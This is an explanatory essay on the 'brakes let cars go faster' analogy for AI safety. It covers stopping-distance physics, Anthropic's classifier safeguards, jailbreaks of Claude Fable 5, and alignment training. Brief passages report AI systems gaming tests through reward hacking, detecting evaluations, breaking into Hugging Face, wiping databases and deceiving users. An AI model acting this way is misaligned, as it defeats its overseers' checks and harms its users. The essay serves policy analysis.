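# The "brakes let cars go faster" analogy for AI safety

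## What the analogy claims and how real brakes set a safe speed

The "brakes let cars go faster" analogy is the claim that safety measures allow AI to be more capable or more widely used, just as brakes allow a car to go faster. People mostly use it to answer the complaint that safety work and regulation only hold AI back.

American and Chinese officials have both used this image. In July 2023 Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's chief science and technology adviser, told a conference in Utah that well-designed AI regulation "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control." She was responding to the worry that rules would cost the United States its race with China, according to Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages*. On 21 January 2025 China's Vice-Premier, Ding Xuexiang, answering a question after his speech at the World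 Economic Forum in Davos, compared AI to driving on an expressway, where a driver who is unsure of the brake will not feel safe pressing the gas pedal. In the official English account, the Chinese Consulate in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), Ding also promises that China will stay out of "excessive international competition."

### An older use of the image

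The comparison is much older than modern AI. The economist Joseph Schumpeter used it in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1943; first published in the United States in 1942) to defend business practices that most economists of the time condemned.

Schumpeter asked why anyone builds an expensive factory when a newer product may ruin it before it has paid for itself. He compared such investment to shooting at a target that is indistinct and moves jerkily. Firms will invest only if something protects them. Some protections are respectable, such as patents, insurance and long contracts. A firm that can't get a patent or insurance may instead keep prices high enough to write off its plant quickly, or build spare capacity to fight off rivals. An official who inspects the firm on a given day sees only high prices and restricted output. Schumpeter argued that over the long run these restrictions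 often protect expansion, and that this is no more paradoxical than saying that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes."

Schumpeter's brakes make investors willing to start, but nobody in his account uses them to stop. His point is therefore close to Ding's about the nervous driver and quite different from the idea of halting before a collision. Firms also control these brakes themselves and use them against rivals, whereas Prabhakar was talking about rules that a government imposes on firms. A large AI company that welcomed costly safety rules because smaller competitors could not afford them would fit Schumpeter's account better than anything Prabhakar described.

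Schumpeter acknowledged that many restrictions do harm output in the long run, and that a cartel system covering the whole economy might sabotage all progress. He thought the net effect depends on the circumstances of each case. He also didn't think his argument counted against state regulation, only against the assumption that every restraint is a loss. Likewise, the AI version shows that a restraint can speed things up, but not whether a particular one does.

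### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the analogy is a short argument.

1. The ability to stop limits a sensible driver's speed.
2. Better brakes shorten the stop, and so raise that limit.
3. AI safety measures limit AI in the same way: how well people can prevent or halt harm limits how far sensible developers and users will go.
4. Therefore better AI safety measures permit more capable AI or wider use of it.

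Premise 1 is a rule for good driving, not a description of how people drive. Under Rule 126 of Britain's Highway Code (*General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*), drivers should choose a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. Courts and legislatures in many American states apply much the same test, called "assured clear distance ahead." The argument doesn't apply to drivers who ignore the rule, because something other than their ability to stop determines their speed. Some AI companies may be like these drivers. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that safety testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its new model, Astra, was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

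Premise 2 is physically sound, with two qualifications. First, brakes can be "better" in several ways. Anti-lock brakes should let the driver keep steering, but the Highway Code warns drivers not to assume that they will stop the car in a shorter distance. Second, better brakes let a vehicle go faster only if its ability to stop is what limits its speed. Racing brakes would not make a tractor with a top speed of 40 km/h any faster. Similarly, if the supply of chips, electricity or money sets the pace of AI, better safety measures will not speed it up.

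The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which assumes that worry about harm holds developers and users back, and that the measures in question reduce the harm they worry about. The conclusion is also only that these measures allow developers to go faster. We would need evidence to know whether developers then use up all of the added margin, which would be risk compensation.

A related argument doesn't assume that the driver is sensible. In *Going faster will only slow AI down*, a newspaper column from September 2026, Thornhill warns that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a public backlash and an overreaction by regulators. On this argument, safety measures keep AI moving by preventing the equivalent of a crash that leads the police to close the road, which even a reckless driver has an interest in avoiding.

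### Three kinds of brake and three kinds of speed

The word "brake" covers at least three different things in AI.

The brakes in the analogy can stand for the model's own dispositions. An AI system is aligned when its own aims and dispositions match what its developers or users intend. An aligned model refuses a request for help with a nerve agent, and stops in the middle of a task when its user tells it to, without anything outside the model forcing it. No part of a car is much like this, and a horse that refuses to walk off a cliff is a closer comparison.

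It can also mean a safeguard, which is a protection placed around a model, such as a filter on inputs or outputs, a monitor of the model's behaviour, a limit on who has access, or a shutdown switch. A good safeguard works whether or not the model is aligned. For this reason, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats training an aligned model as one line of defence and the protections around it as another, in case the training fails.

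"Brakes" can also mean the power to halt development. In capability restraint, people deliberately slow, limit or halt the development or deployment of more capable AI. When OpenAI found that Astra was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Rodriguez describes this as tapping the brakes.

Prabhakar said "regulation," which could involve any of these. A law might require a company to test its model's dispositions or run a monitor on it, or might let a government stop a training run. Agreeing that "regulation is like brakes" therefore doesn't commit someone to a specific measure.

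"Faster" is just as loose. It may mean more capability, more deployment, or reaching a given level of either one sooner. Capability is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. Deployment means putting an AI system to use, and its extent depends on how many people use the system, for which tasks and with how much autonomy. Deployment can grow while capability stays the same. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini exactly as they do today while businesses kept finding new uses for them. Capability can also increase more slowly without stopping. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still wants more powerful AI but wants companies to take longer getting there.

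*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) defines the difference between "more capable" and "sooner" exactly, using a mathematical model of AI development during a period of very rapid progress. The model includes two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from keeping an AI system in use at a given level of capability, so it grows every month. Step hazard comes from moving up to a stronger system, since nobody can be sure beforehand what the new one will be like, and its total depends on how far the lab climbs. At full speed, the whole climb takes 18 months. A lab that takes 36 months climbs the same steps, so the delay adds nothing to the step hazard, but the lab is exposed to the state hazard for twice as long. It also has more time for safety research, which lowers both hazards at every later level. Whether the slower climb is safer depends on whether the research reduces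 the danger by more than the longer exposure increases it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favors delaying the development of AI as broadly capable as people. If new AI systems replace old ones twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety research, so the world reaches every level of capability having made less progress on safety. Cars have no equivalent, because driving more slowly does not improve a car's brakes.

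A lot of disagreement about the analogy comes from switching between these meanings. If a bank lets an AI agent issue refunds because a monitor catches the bad ones, a safeguard has allowed wider deployment, and the analogy fits well. But this doesn't show that the monitor makes it safe to train a much more capable system, let alone to do so this year. An opponent can make the reverse mistake by noting that a pause in training delays the next model, which is true by definition, and concluding that safety slows AI, even though the pause hasn't affected the bank's refunds. Capability restraint can make AI arrive sooner only indirectly, for instance if a lab, knowing it can halt, starts something it would otherwise have put off.

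### How stopping distance sets the speed

Take a driver travelling at speed *v* who can see clear road for a distance *d*. Something blocks the road at the far end. The driver needs a reaction time *t* to notice it, decide to stop and get a foot onto the pedal, and during that time the car covers a distance *v·t*. Then the brakes act, slowing the car at a steady rate *a*. They have to take away all of the car's energy of motion, ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass. A braking force of *m·a* acting over a distance *s* takes away *m·a·s*. Setting the two equal gives *s* = *v*²/(2*a*), and the mass drops out. The stopping distance is the sum of the two stretches, and at the highest safe speed it exactly uses up the visible road:

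*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

This is a quadratic equation in *v*. Multiplying through by 2*a* gives *v*² + 2*at·v* − 2*ad* = 0, and its positive solution is

*v* = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*)

The Code of Virginia's *Tables of speed and stopping distances* uses a perception and reaction time of 1.5 seconds, which is reasonable for an alert driver. Engineers at the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT) assume a cautious deceleration of 11.2 feet per second squared (about 3.4 m/s²) when they design roads. A car with good tyres braking hard on a dry road can decelerate at about twice that rate. The table gives the highest safe speed for several combinations of inputs.

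| Visible road | Reaction time | Deceleration | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1.5 s | 3.5 m/s² | 78 km/h |
| 100 m | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 102 km/h |
| 100 m | 3 s | 7 m/s² | 79 km/h |
| 50 m | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 65 km/h |
| 100 m | 9.1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 34 km/h |
| 100 m | 9.1 s | 7 m/s² | 37 km/h |

Doubling the braking raises the safe speed from 78 to 102 km/h, so premise 2 is right. But increasing the reaction time from 1.5 to 3 seconds removes nearly all of that gain. Halving the visible road from 100 to 50 metres lowers the safe speed even more, so that a driver with strong brakes has to go more slowly than one with weak brakes who can see the full 100 metres.

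Drivers often can't see far ahead. A chart in the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Braking Distances as Speed Increases* gives the reach of low-beam headlights as about 150 feet, or 46 metres. A driver with strong brakes and a 1.5-second reaction time can stop within that distance from about 61 km/h, which is below the 96 km/h speed limit for cars on an ordinary two-way British country road.

The long reaction times in the table are design values from AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019), the standard American guide for road engineers. The guide calls for extra visible road wherever drivers face cluttered or surprising situations. It allows 3.0 seconds before the brakes go on for a stop on a rural road, and 9.1 seconds for a stop on an urban one, where the driver has more to take in and choose between. At 9.1 seconds, doubling the braking adds about 2 km/h.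 Even perfect brakes, which would stop the car the moment the driver touched the pedal, would add little more, because *v* can never exceed *d*/*t*, and 100 metres divided by 9.1 seconds is about 40 km/h.

Brakes account for less of a car's stopping distance than people tend to think. Even with a quick reaction time of 1.5 seconds, a car that decelerates at 7 m/s² covers more ground before the brakes act than after at every speed below 76 km/h. The road safety charity Brake made this point in criticising the official British figures. Its spokesman said in *new figures show highway code falls short on stopping distances* that braking technology has improved, but that perceiving and reacting still make up the larger part of the stop at most speeds, and that the average driver takes more than twice as long over them as the Highway Code allows.

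A mistake about reaction time is also dangerous. Suppose a driver with strong brakes can see 100 metres ahead and chooses to drive at 102 km/h, expecting to react in 1.5 seconds. If the driver takes 3 seconds instead, the car travels 85 metres before it begins to slow and hits an obstacle at that distance at about 88 km/h, even though the brakes work perfectly.

### What corresponds to seeing, reacting and braking in AI

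Better brakes raise the safe speed only for a driver who can see far enough and react quickly enough to use them. Taking the analogy seriously means finding a counterpart in AI for each term of the formula.

Sight distance naturally corresponds to how far ahead developers can predict what a system will be able to do and how it will behave. In the simple model in *Against racing to AGI*, an actor's safety range is the level of capability it can develop or deploy safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached so far. Deployment is safe if and only if the safety range lies above the frontier. Risk evaluation tracks and forecasts both. In a car, the safety range would be the highest safe speed, and the capability frontier would be the speedometer reading. A driver can trust the speedometer, but testers have a harder time judging an AI system. Rodriguez reports that about half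 the time, Astra could detect that it was being tested. Good behaviour in a test that a model has detected is weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise, which shortens *d* in the formula.

Reaction time corresponds to the time between the first sign of a danger and a working response to it. Somebody has to notice the problem, persuade others that it is real, decide what to do and put the remedy in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares τ_AI, the typical time between important changes in capability reaching deployment, with τ_response, the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. If τ_AI is shorter, the next change arrives before people have dealt with the last. That need not be a disaster, since the changes may be small and the existing safety margins wide. The gap between capability and control is sure to widen only when capability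 grows faster than control, which is harder to show. Some responses, such as a software fix, can be quick, but those that need new standards or agreement between institutions usually take longer, just as the urban driver needs longer than the rural one (9.1 seconds rather than 3).

The research group AI Impacts builds an argument about human extinction on the same point, that even perfect brakes are no use to a driver without time to react. Its page *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (x-risk is existential risk) lists several kinds of speed that might leave people in that position. AI systems may act much faster than the people they replace. New AI systems may arrive faster than comparable technologies did in the past, and may in turn produce other technologies, including weapons, unusually fast. Society may change faster as a result. The page gives a good reply,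 that AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, so that *t* shrinks while *v* grows. It is not obvious which change will outweigh the other.

Braking strength corresponds to how much harm a measure prevents once it acts, which is usually some but not all. Digital Trends, citing The Washington Post, describes militants in northern Yemen who used Anthropic's model Claude while developing rocket guidance software. Claude blocked many of their requests but let some through, and the militants did not succeed in developing the weapons. A partial brake like this may still be worth having in AI, although a car whose brakes worked only most of the time would fail inspection.

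The formula assumes that the car holds a steady speed while the driver reacts, which looks especially doubtful for AI. Google DeepMind's paper treats it as plausible that AI systems will automate research, that this research will produce better AI systems, and that progress will therefore accelerate. Suppose a car gains 2 metres per second every second until the brakes go on, which is mild acceleration for a modern car. With 100 metres of view, strong brakes and a 3-second reaction, the highest safe speed when the obstacle comes into view drops from 79 to about 63 km/h. DeepMind proposes using AI to speed up the response too, so that developers can still react to new risks as they appear. If that brought the reaction time back down to 1.5 seconds, the safe speed would rise to about 93 km/h, provided that the AI systems used to speed up the response are reliable.

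## The case that safety measures let AI go further

Supporters of the analogy describe four ways safety measures could let AI go further. Customers may use AI more once they trust it. A developer may refuse to release a powerful model until protections are in place. Training a model to do what people intend may make it more useful. And by preventing a disaster, safety measures may spare the whole industry a political backlash.

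### Trust and adoption

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up to test advanced models. Asked whether safety and innovation are in tension, Kelly gave a well-known short version of the trust argument: "safety enables trust, which enables adoption, which enables innovation" (TIME, *Elizabeth Kelly*, 2024). Kelly had said almost the same a few weeks earlier at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The host, Gregory Allen, said that far fewer people would buy an electric car with a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames, and that more would buy it if the maker made it safer (CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, 2024).

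Each link in Kelly's chain depends on a further condition. Safety produces trust only if customers can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Trust produces adoption only if distrust, rather than price or quality, was keeping customers away. Adoption produces innovation only if developers put the extra money and experience into better products. Allen's car buyers would soon hear about the fires, but a hospital comparing two AI models can't easily find out which will misbehave more often. Kelly's institute was meant to help by testing models before release and publishing guidance. Kelly gave TIME no measurements of any of the links.

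Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar argument at a conference in Singapore in May 2025, using seat belts instead of brakes. Tang (2025) reported in *Safety measures can spur AI's growth, not stifle it* that Song said seat belts had not slowed the car industry and had made drivers more confident. Seat belts make a crash less harmful, but they don't shorten a car's stopping distance. Song's comparison therefore supports the claim that protection makes people willing to use a technology, but not the claim that it makes a higher speed safe for everyone else on the road.

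Hubert Pun, a professor of management studies at Ivey Business School in Canada, goes back to brakes, and specifically to those of Formula 1 cars. In a 2026 white paper for company directors, Pun argues that a racing car has brakes to make high speeds possible, and that governance does the same for a company adopting AI. Ivey Business School describes three tests that Pun wants boards to apply to each AI project:

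- **Reversibility**, which Pun calls the brake, is the ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure before the harm becomes irreversible. The time available might be milliseconds for a live chatbot, days for an internal productivity tool and weeks for a strategic report.
- **Stewardship**, the driver, means that one named person answers for what the system produces and knows enough to challenge the technical team.
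- **Criticality**, the road conditions, is the damage a failure would do. It depends on the use and not the tool, since a summary of an internal meeting and a legal disclosure to customers may come from the same software.

A project that does well on all three can go ahead, while one with slow recovery, unclear ownership or very serious consequences should pause. This is closer to the stopping-distance formula than Kelly's or Song's version is, because it compares the time a company needs with the time it has. Here, "faster" means wider deployment inside one company.

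The failures that Ivey Business School lists, however, don't help the argument much. They include invented citations in official reports, chatbots that made false promises, and coding agents that wiped entire databases. In each case an organization went ahead with AI without good enough governance. These cases are a reason to improve governance, but they don't show that poor governance had been holding anyone back.

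### Safeguards as a condition of release

Developers' safety frameworks provide firmer evidence, because a company uses them to state in advance what it won't release and what would change that decision. The most detailed early case is Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at that time committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless protections kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached one of the policy's capability thresholds, or if Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below it, the company had to adopt a stricter set of protections, known as an AI Safety Level (ASL). The relevant threshold for Opus 4 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it if it could "significantly assist" people with only a basic scientific education in obtaining,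 producing or deploying them.

Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some of the proxy tests for this kind of work. Some outside testers also found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it launched the model under the stricter ASL-3 protections.

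Those protections mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards across many requests. Anthropic's advisers thought that someone trying to make a weapon would need help over a long period, so the company didn't try to hide single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. The central safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous material. To build them, Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial conversations of each sort, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. Slower monitors looked for what the classifiers had missed. Anthropic also offered outside researchers money for reporting jailbreaks and aimed to patch new ones within days to weeks. Vetted organizations with a legitimate need could get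 exemptions.

A thief who copied the model could run it without these safeguards, so ASL-3 also covered security. Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It also limited how fast data could leave its systems. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit would slow a theft and give Anthropic more time to notice and react, much as a lower speed gives a driver more time to react.

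The ASL-3 safeguards let Anthropic release Opus 4 before it had finished assessing how dangerous the model was. Without them, its policy would have required it to wait until tests ruled the danger out, and Anthropic reported that such tests take longer as models get closer to a threshold. Similarly, a driver in fog might fit stronger brakes instead of waiting for the fog to lift. The safety of the release depends on how good the safeguards are, just as the driver's safety depends on the brakes.

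But Anthropic had set this limit itself and could remove it. According to Firstpost, in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause training or delay releases when a model's abilities outpaced its safeguards, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the new version the policy's most significant update yet. If a company will release a model even without adequate safeguards, the safeguards are not what makes the release possible.

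### Who could use Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's actions after February 2026 are therefore a better test than its earlier promises. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix such flaws. It did not release the model to the public. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that wider use of models this capable would need better safeguards to detect and block their most dangerous outputs.

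Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model to the public with safeguards, as Claude Fable 5, and to vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted, as Claude Mythos 5. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place when classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

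So the safeguards did determine who could use what. The public and the partners got the same underlying model at the same price, so the safeguards were the main difference between the two versions. Anthropic had stated the condition in April, before it had a product that met it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) cites that statement and adds that OpenAI treats its cybersecurity models similarly, giving unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies. The arrangement was still in place in November, when Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described the Fable line as a way to release Mythos-level capabilities more broadly.

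This is good evidence that safeguards let Anthropic deploy its models more widely, but not that they let it build more capable ones. Anthropic had already trained Mythos Preview when it decided that the safeguards for a public release weren't ready. Computing capacity also limited deployment. At the June launch, Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity.

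To release Fable 5 early, Anthropic accepted that it would block many harmless requests. It set the classifier's cutoff well within the range of harmless requests, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past the cutoff would still reach only harmless material. Anthropic called the gap between the cutoff and dangerous material a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone writing marketing copy would hardly notice the blocking, but most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so a biologist using Fable 5 at launch often got no benefit from the new model.

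On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model because officials thought a safeguard had failed. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its classifiers. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the company acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

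Supporters of the enabling view can point out that doubts about a safeguard stopped a leading model within hours, and that the model came back after its maker, Anthropic, improved the safeguard. But Anthropic thought the government had set the bar far too high. It had tested weaker models already on sale and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments," because nobody can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. On that account, safeguards make release possible only if the government accepts imperfect ones.

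Safeguards can also damage the trust that Kelly expected them to create. Anthropic at first switched some Fable 5 users who were building their own AI systems to a weaker model without telling them. After researchers complained, it agreed to make the switch visible, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic also began keeping data from its Mythos-class models for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and admitted that this hurt it with business customers. By November it was preparing to run the safety monitoring on data stored in customers' own infrastructure, so that it would not have to keep the data itself. Customers had apparently objected to how Anthropic was watching for misuse, and a better-designed safeguard could address that objection while keeping the protection.

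### Training that makes a model more useful

There is older evidence that alignment training, which works on the model itself, can make it much more useful.

In 2022 Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced the InstructGPT models. They started from GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next piece of text on the internet. Predicting plausible text is not always helpful, since GPT-3 might respond to a user's question with a list of further questions.

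The researchers changed this in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. In the last step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the researchers had the language model write new answers, scored each one with the reward model, and adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher.

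When contractors compared answers to prompts like those OpenAI's customers had sent in, they preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and models with more of them are usually stronger.) Alignment training had made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size. When the models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. The extra training of the largest model used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. OpenAI made these models the default for its customers in 2022, and trained ChatGPT by a similar method later that year.

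Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, is the enabling view's best example of a safety technique that led to wider use. It lowered scores on some standard language tests, a loss known as an alignment tax, but the researchers removed most of that loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. The technique also made money, which is why Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this kind of alignment work speeds up products.

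It is less clear that InstructGPT had better brakes. It invented facts less often than GPT-3 and produced less toxic text when instructed to be respectful, but it produced more when instructed to be toxic. The training had mainly made the model better at following instructions, which resembles better steering. Better steering makes a car safer when the driver is careful, but more dangerous when the driver wants to hurt people. We also can't infer much from the experiment about whether aligning a model against much rarer and more serious behavior, such as deceiving its developers, would make it more useful.

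*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), by Yang, Lu, Wang and Zhou of Shanghai AI Laboratory, makes a more ambitious claim. It proposes that AI capability and safety should rise together, following the 45-degree line on a graph with one on each axis. The "law" is a recommendation that a developer could break. The angle also has no exact meaning, because capability and safety have no common unit, and rescaling one axis would change the angle without changing the models.

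The laboratory then tried to build a model that followed this path. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes how the laboratory trained an existing model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, further by reinforcement learning, with automatic checkers that scored its answers for safety and other qualities. The model's average results on safety tests improved by 46.54%, and its general abilities did not suffer. This is a counterexample to the claim that a safer model must be a weaker one. It doesn't show that safety caused a gain in capability, because the same training also rewarded good general reasoning. To isolate the effect of the safety training, the laboratory would need to compare SafeWork-R1 with a copy that had received the reasoning training without the safety training.

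### Avoiding a backlash

Thornhill's argument that a disaster could cause a backlash doesn't depend on customers being trusting or developers being cautious. Kelly made the same point more mildly in 2024, telling CSIS that something going wrong can be one of the biggest blockers to innovation. In this argument, the "brake" can be any measure that prevents the disaster.

If safety measures let AI go further, companies already have a selfish reason to be careful. Allen asked Kelly why, in that case, the government needed a safety institute. Kelly replied that the stakes were high, that government had national security expertise that companies lacked, and that different laboratories were following different standards. There is also an economic reason, since a backlash hits everyone but only those who adopt safeguards pay to prevent it.

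Suppose five companies of equal size would each lose $10 billion if a disaster led governments to shut the industry down for a while. One of them could lower the probability of this by 10 percentage points by spending $2 billion on safeguards. That would save the industry an expected $5 billion, more than the safeguards cost. But the company that paid for them would itself save only an expected $1 billion, leaving it $1 billion worse off. Safety measures can therefore keep an industry operating even when no single company has enough reason to adopt them. Rules that apply to all five would solve the problem, so Thornhill's argument supports regulation better than it supports leaving safety to the companies.

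It is hard to say how large a disaster would have to be to bring a crackdown. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows that a government may act on much less than a disaster, but it covered only one company's models and lasted less than three weeks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was serious and widely reported, but it did not stop the industry or even OpenAI, which paused some of its training in the following months and still released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December. Thornhill may still be right about a catastrophe that kills people, but not every failure brings a crackdown.

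### Whether a lack of safety is what limits deployment

If companies already sell unsafe models and customers already use them, making the models safer won't increase their use much, though it may be good for other reasons.

Results from Gray Swan, an AI security startup, suggest that many sellers are not holding back. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. A coding agent might alter a test so that its broken program passes. Gray Swan gave models 25 scenarios and recorded how often they cheated. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

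One model on the market cheats in well over half of such runs, while another almost never does. Other tests found a similar spread. When attackers hid malicious instructions in material that a model was reading, they succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against the best model and 94.3% of the time against the worst, which was from Nvidia. If lack of safety were a firm limit on release, the models that did worst on these tests would not have been released.

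People who hold the enabling view can answer that a model can be on sale without many people trusting it with anything important, and that the tracker doesn't measure how much customers use each model. Customers also may not have known about the differences between models, since most public information on model safety has come from the developers' own tests. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, hopes that publishing the results will start a "race to the top." If customers now move towards the models that cheat least, that will provide some of the missing evidence for Kelly's link between safety and adoption.

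Their best answer is that the limit may apply only where the stakes are high or the AI system works for a long time without supervision. Pun's distinction between a meeting summary and a legal disclosure supports this. A user can read and correct a meeting summary, so an occasional bad one matters little. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 also left more than 95% of sessions unaffected and concentrated on a few dangerous subjects.

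Small cheating rates matter in long unsupervised jobs. Suppose a job gives an agent *n* chances to cheat, and the agent takes each one independently with probability *p*. The probability that it cheats at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If a customer will accept at most a 10% risk of this, the longest acceptable job is the one with the largest *n* that stays within that limit. The table applies this calculation to Gray Swan's rates.

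| Model | Cheating rate | Risk of cheating at least once in 10 chances | Most chances at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99% | 0 |

These figures are only illustrative. Gray Swan's scenarios test for cheating, so ordinary work may offer fewer chances to cheat, and a model that cheats once may well be more likely to do so again. Still, the differences between models are large. A cautious customer could give GPT-6.2 Astra a job about six times as long as it could give Claude Fable 5.2, and could not leave the other two models alone for even one step of this kind. In a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan similarly argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero,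 because agents have chances to cheat many times a day.

The analogy works well for this customer. Cutting the rate from 0.8% to 0.1% would raise the longest acceptable job from 13 chances to 105, so better alignment would directly increase the AI's autonomy. But not every customer is so cautious. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which people had given AI agents enough freedom to misbehave, and the agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of these cases, agents both exceeded their instructions and deceived someone.

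Many customers also hold back simply because the AI system can't do the job well enough. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Claude Fable 5.2 led Anthropic's November comparison with 41.3%. An employer who expects unacceptable work on more than half of such projects has reason to keep hiring people even if the agent is safe. As models get better at the work, fewer employers will have that reason, and more will have to decide how long they are willing to leave an agent unsupervised.

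## The case that safety measures mainly slow AI

Critics of AI regulation tend to think that safety measures mainly slow AI, as brakes slow a car. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in his October 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* reprints the passage, which lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix. On this view, slowing AI is like slowing an ambulance, because people die if it arrives late.

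### What a delay costs

*Winning the AI Future*, an August 2025 talk from the R Street Institute, argues that rules written too early threaten economic growth, health and America's lead over China. It says that heart disease and cancer killed 1.3 million people in the previous year, and that AI offers the best chance yet of finding cures.

Suppose AI will eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths. Then each year of delay means 130,000 more deaths, and six weeks means about 15,000. This is a strong argument against any delay that achieves nothing. But if the delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, the lives saved that way count too. For a disaster that would kill 100 million people, lowering the probability by 0.13 percentage points would save an expected 130,000 lives, enough to offset a year's delay.

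Critics mostly doubt that there is a disaster to prevent. In May 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar and now chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, called the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence legitimate but "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for," according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, writing in The Blaze (2026), recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam, and that no catastrophe followed. That false alarm shows that developers can overestimate a danger, but it is weak evidence about models that can find serious flaws in every major operating system.

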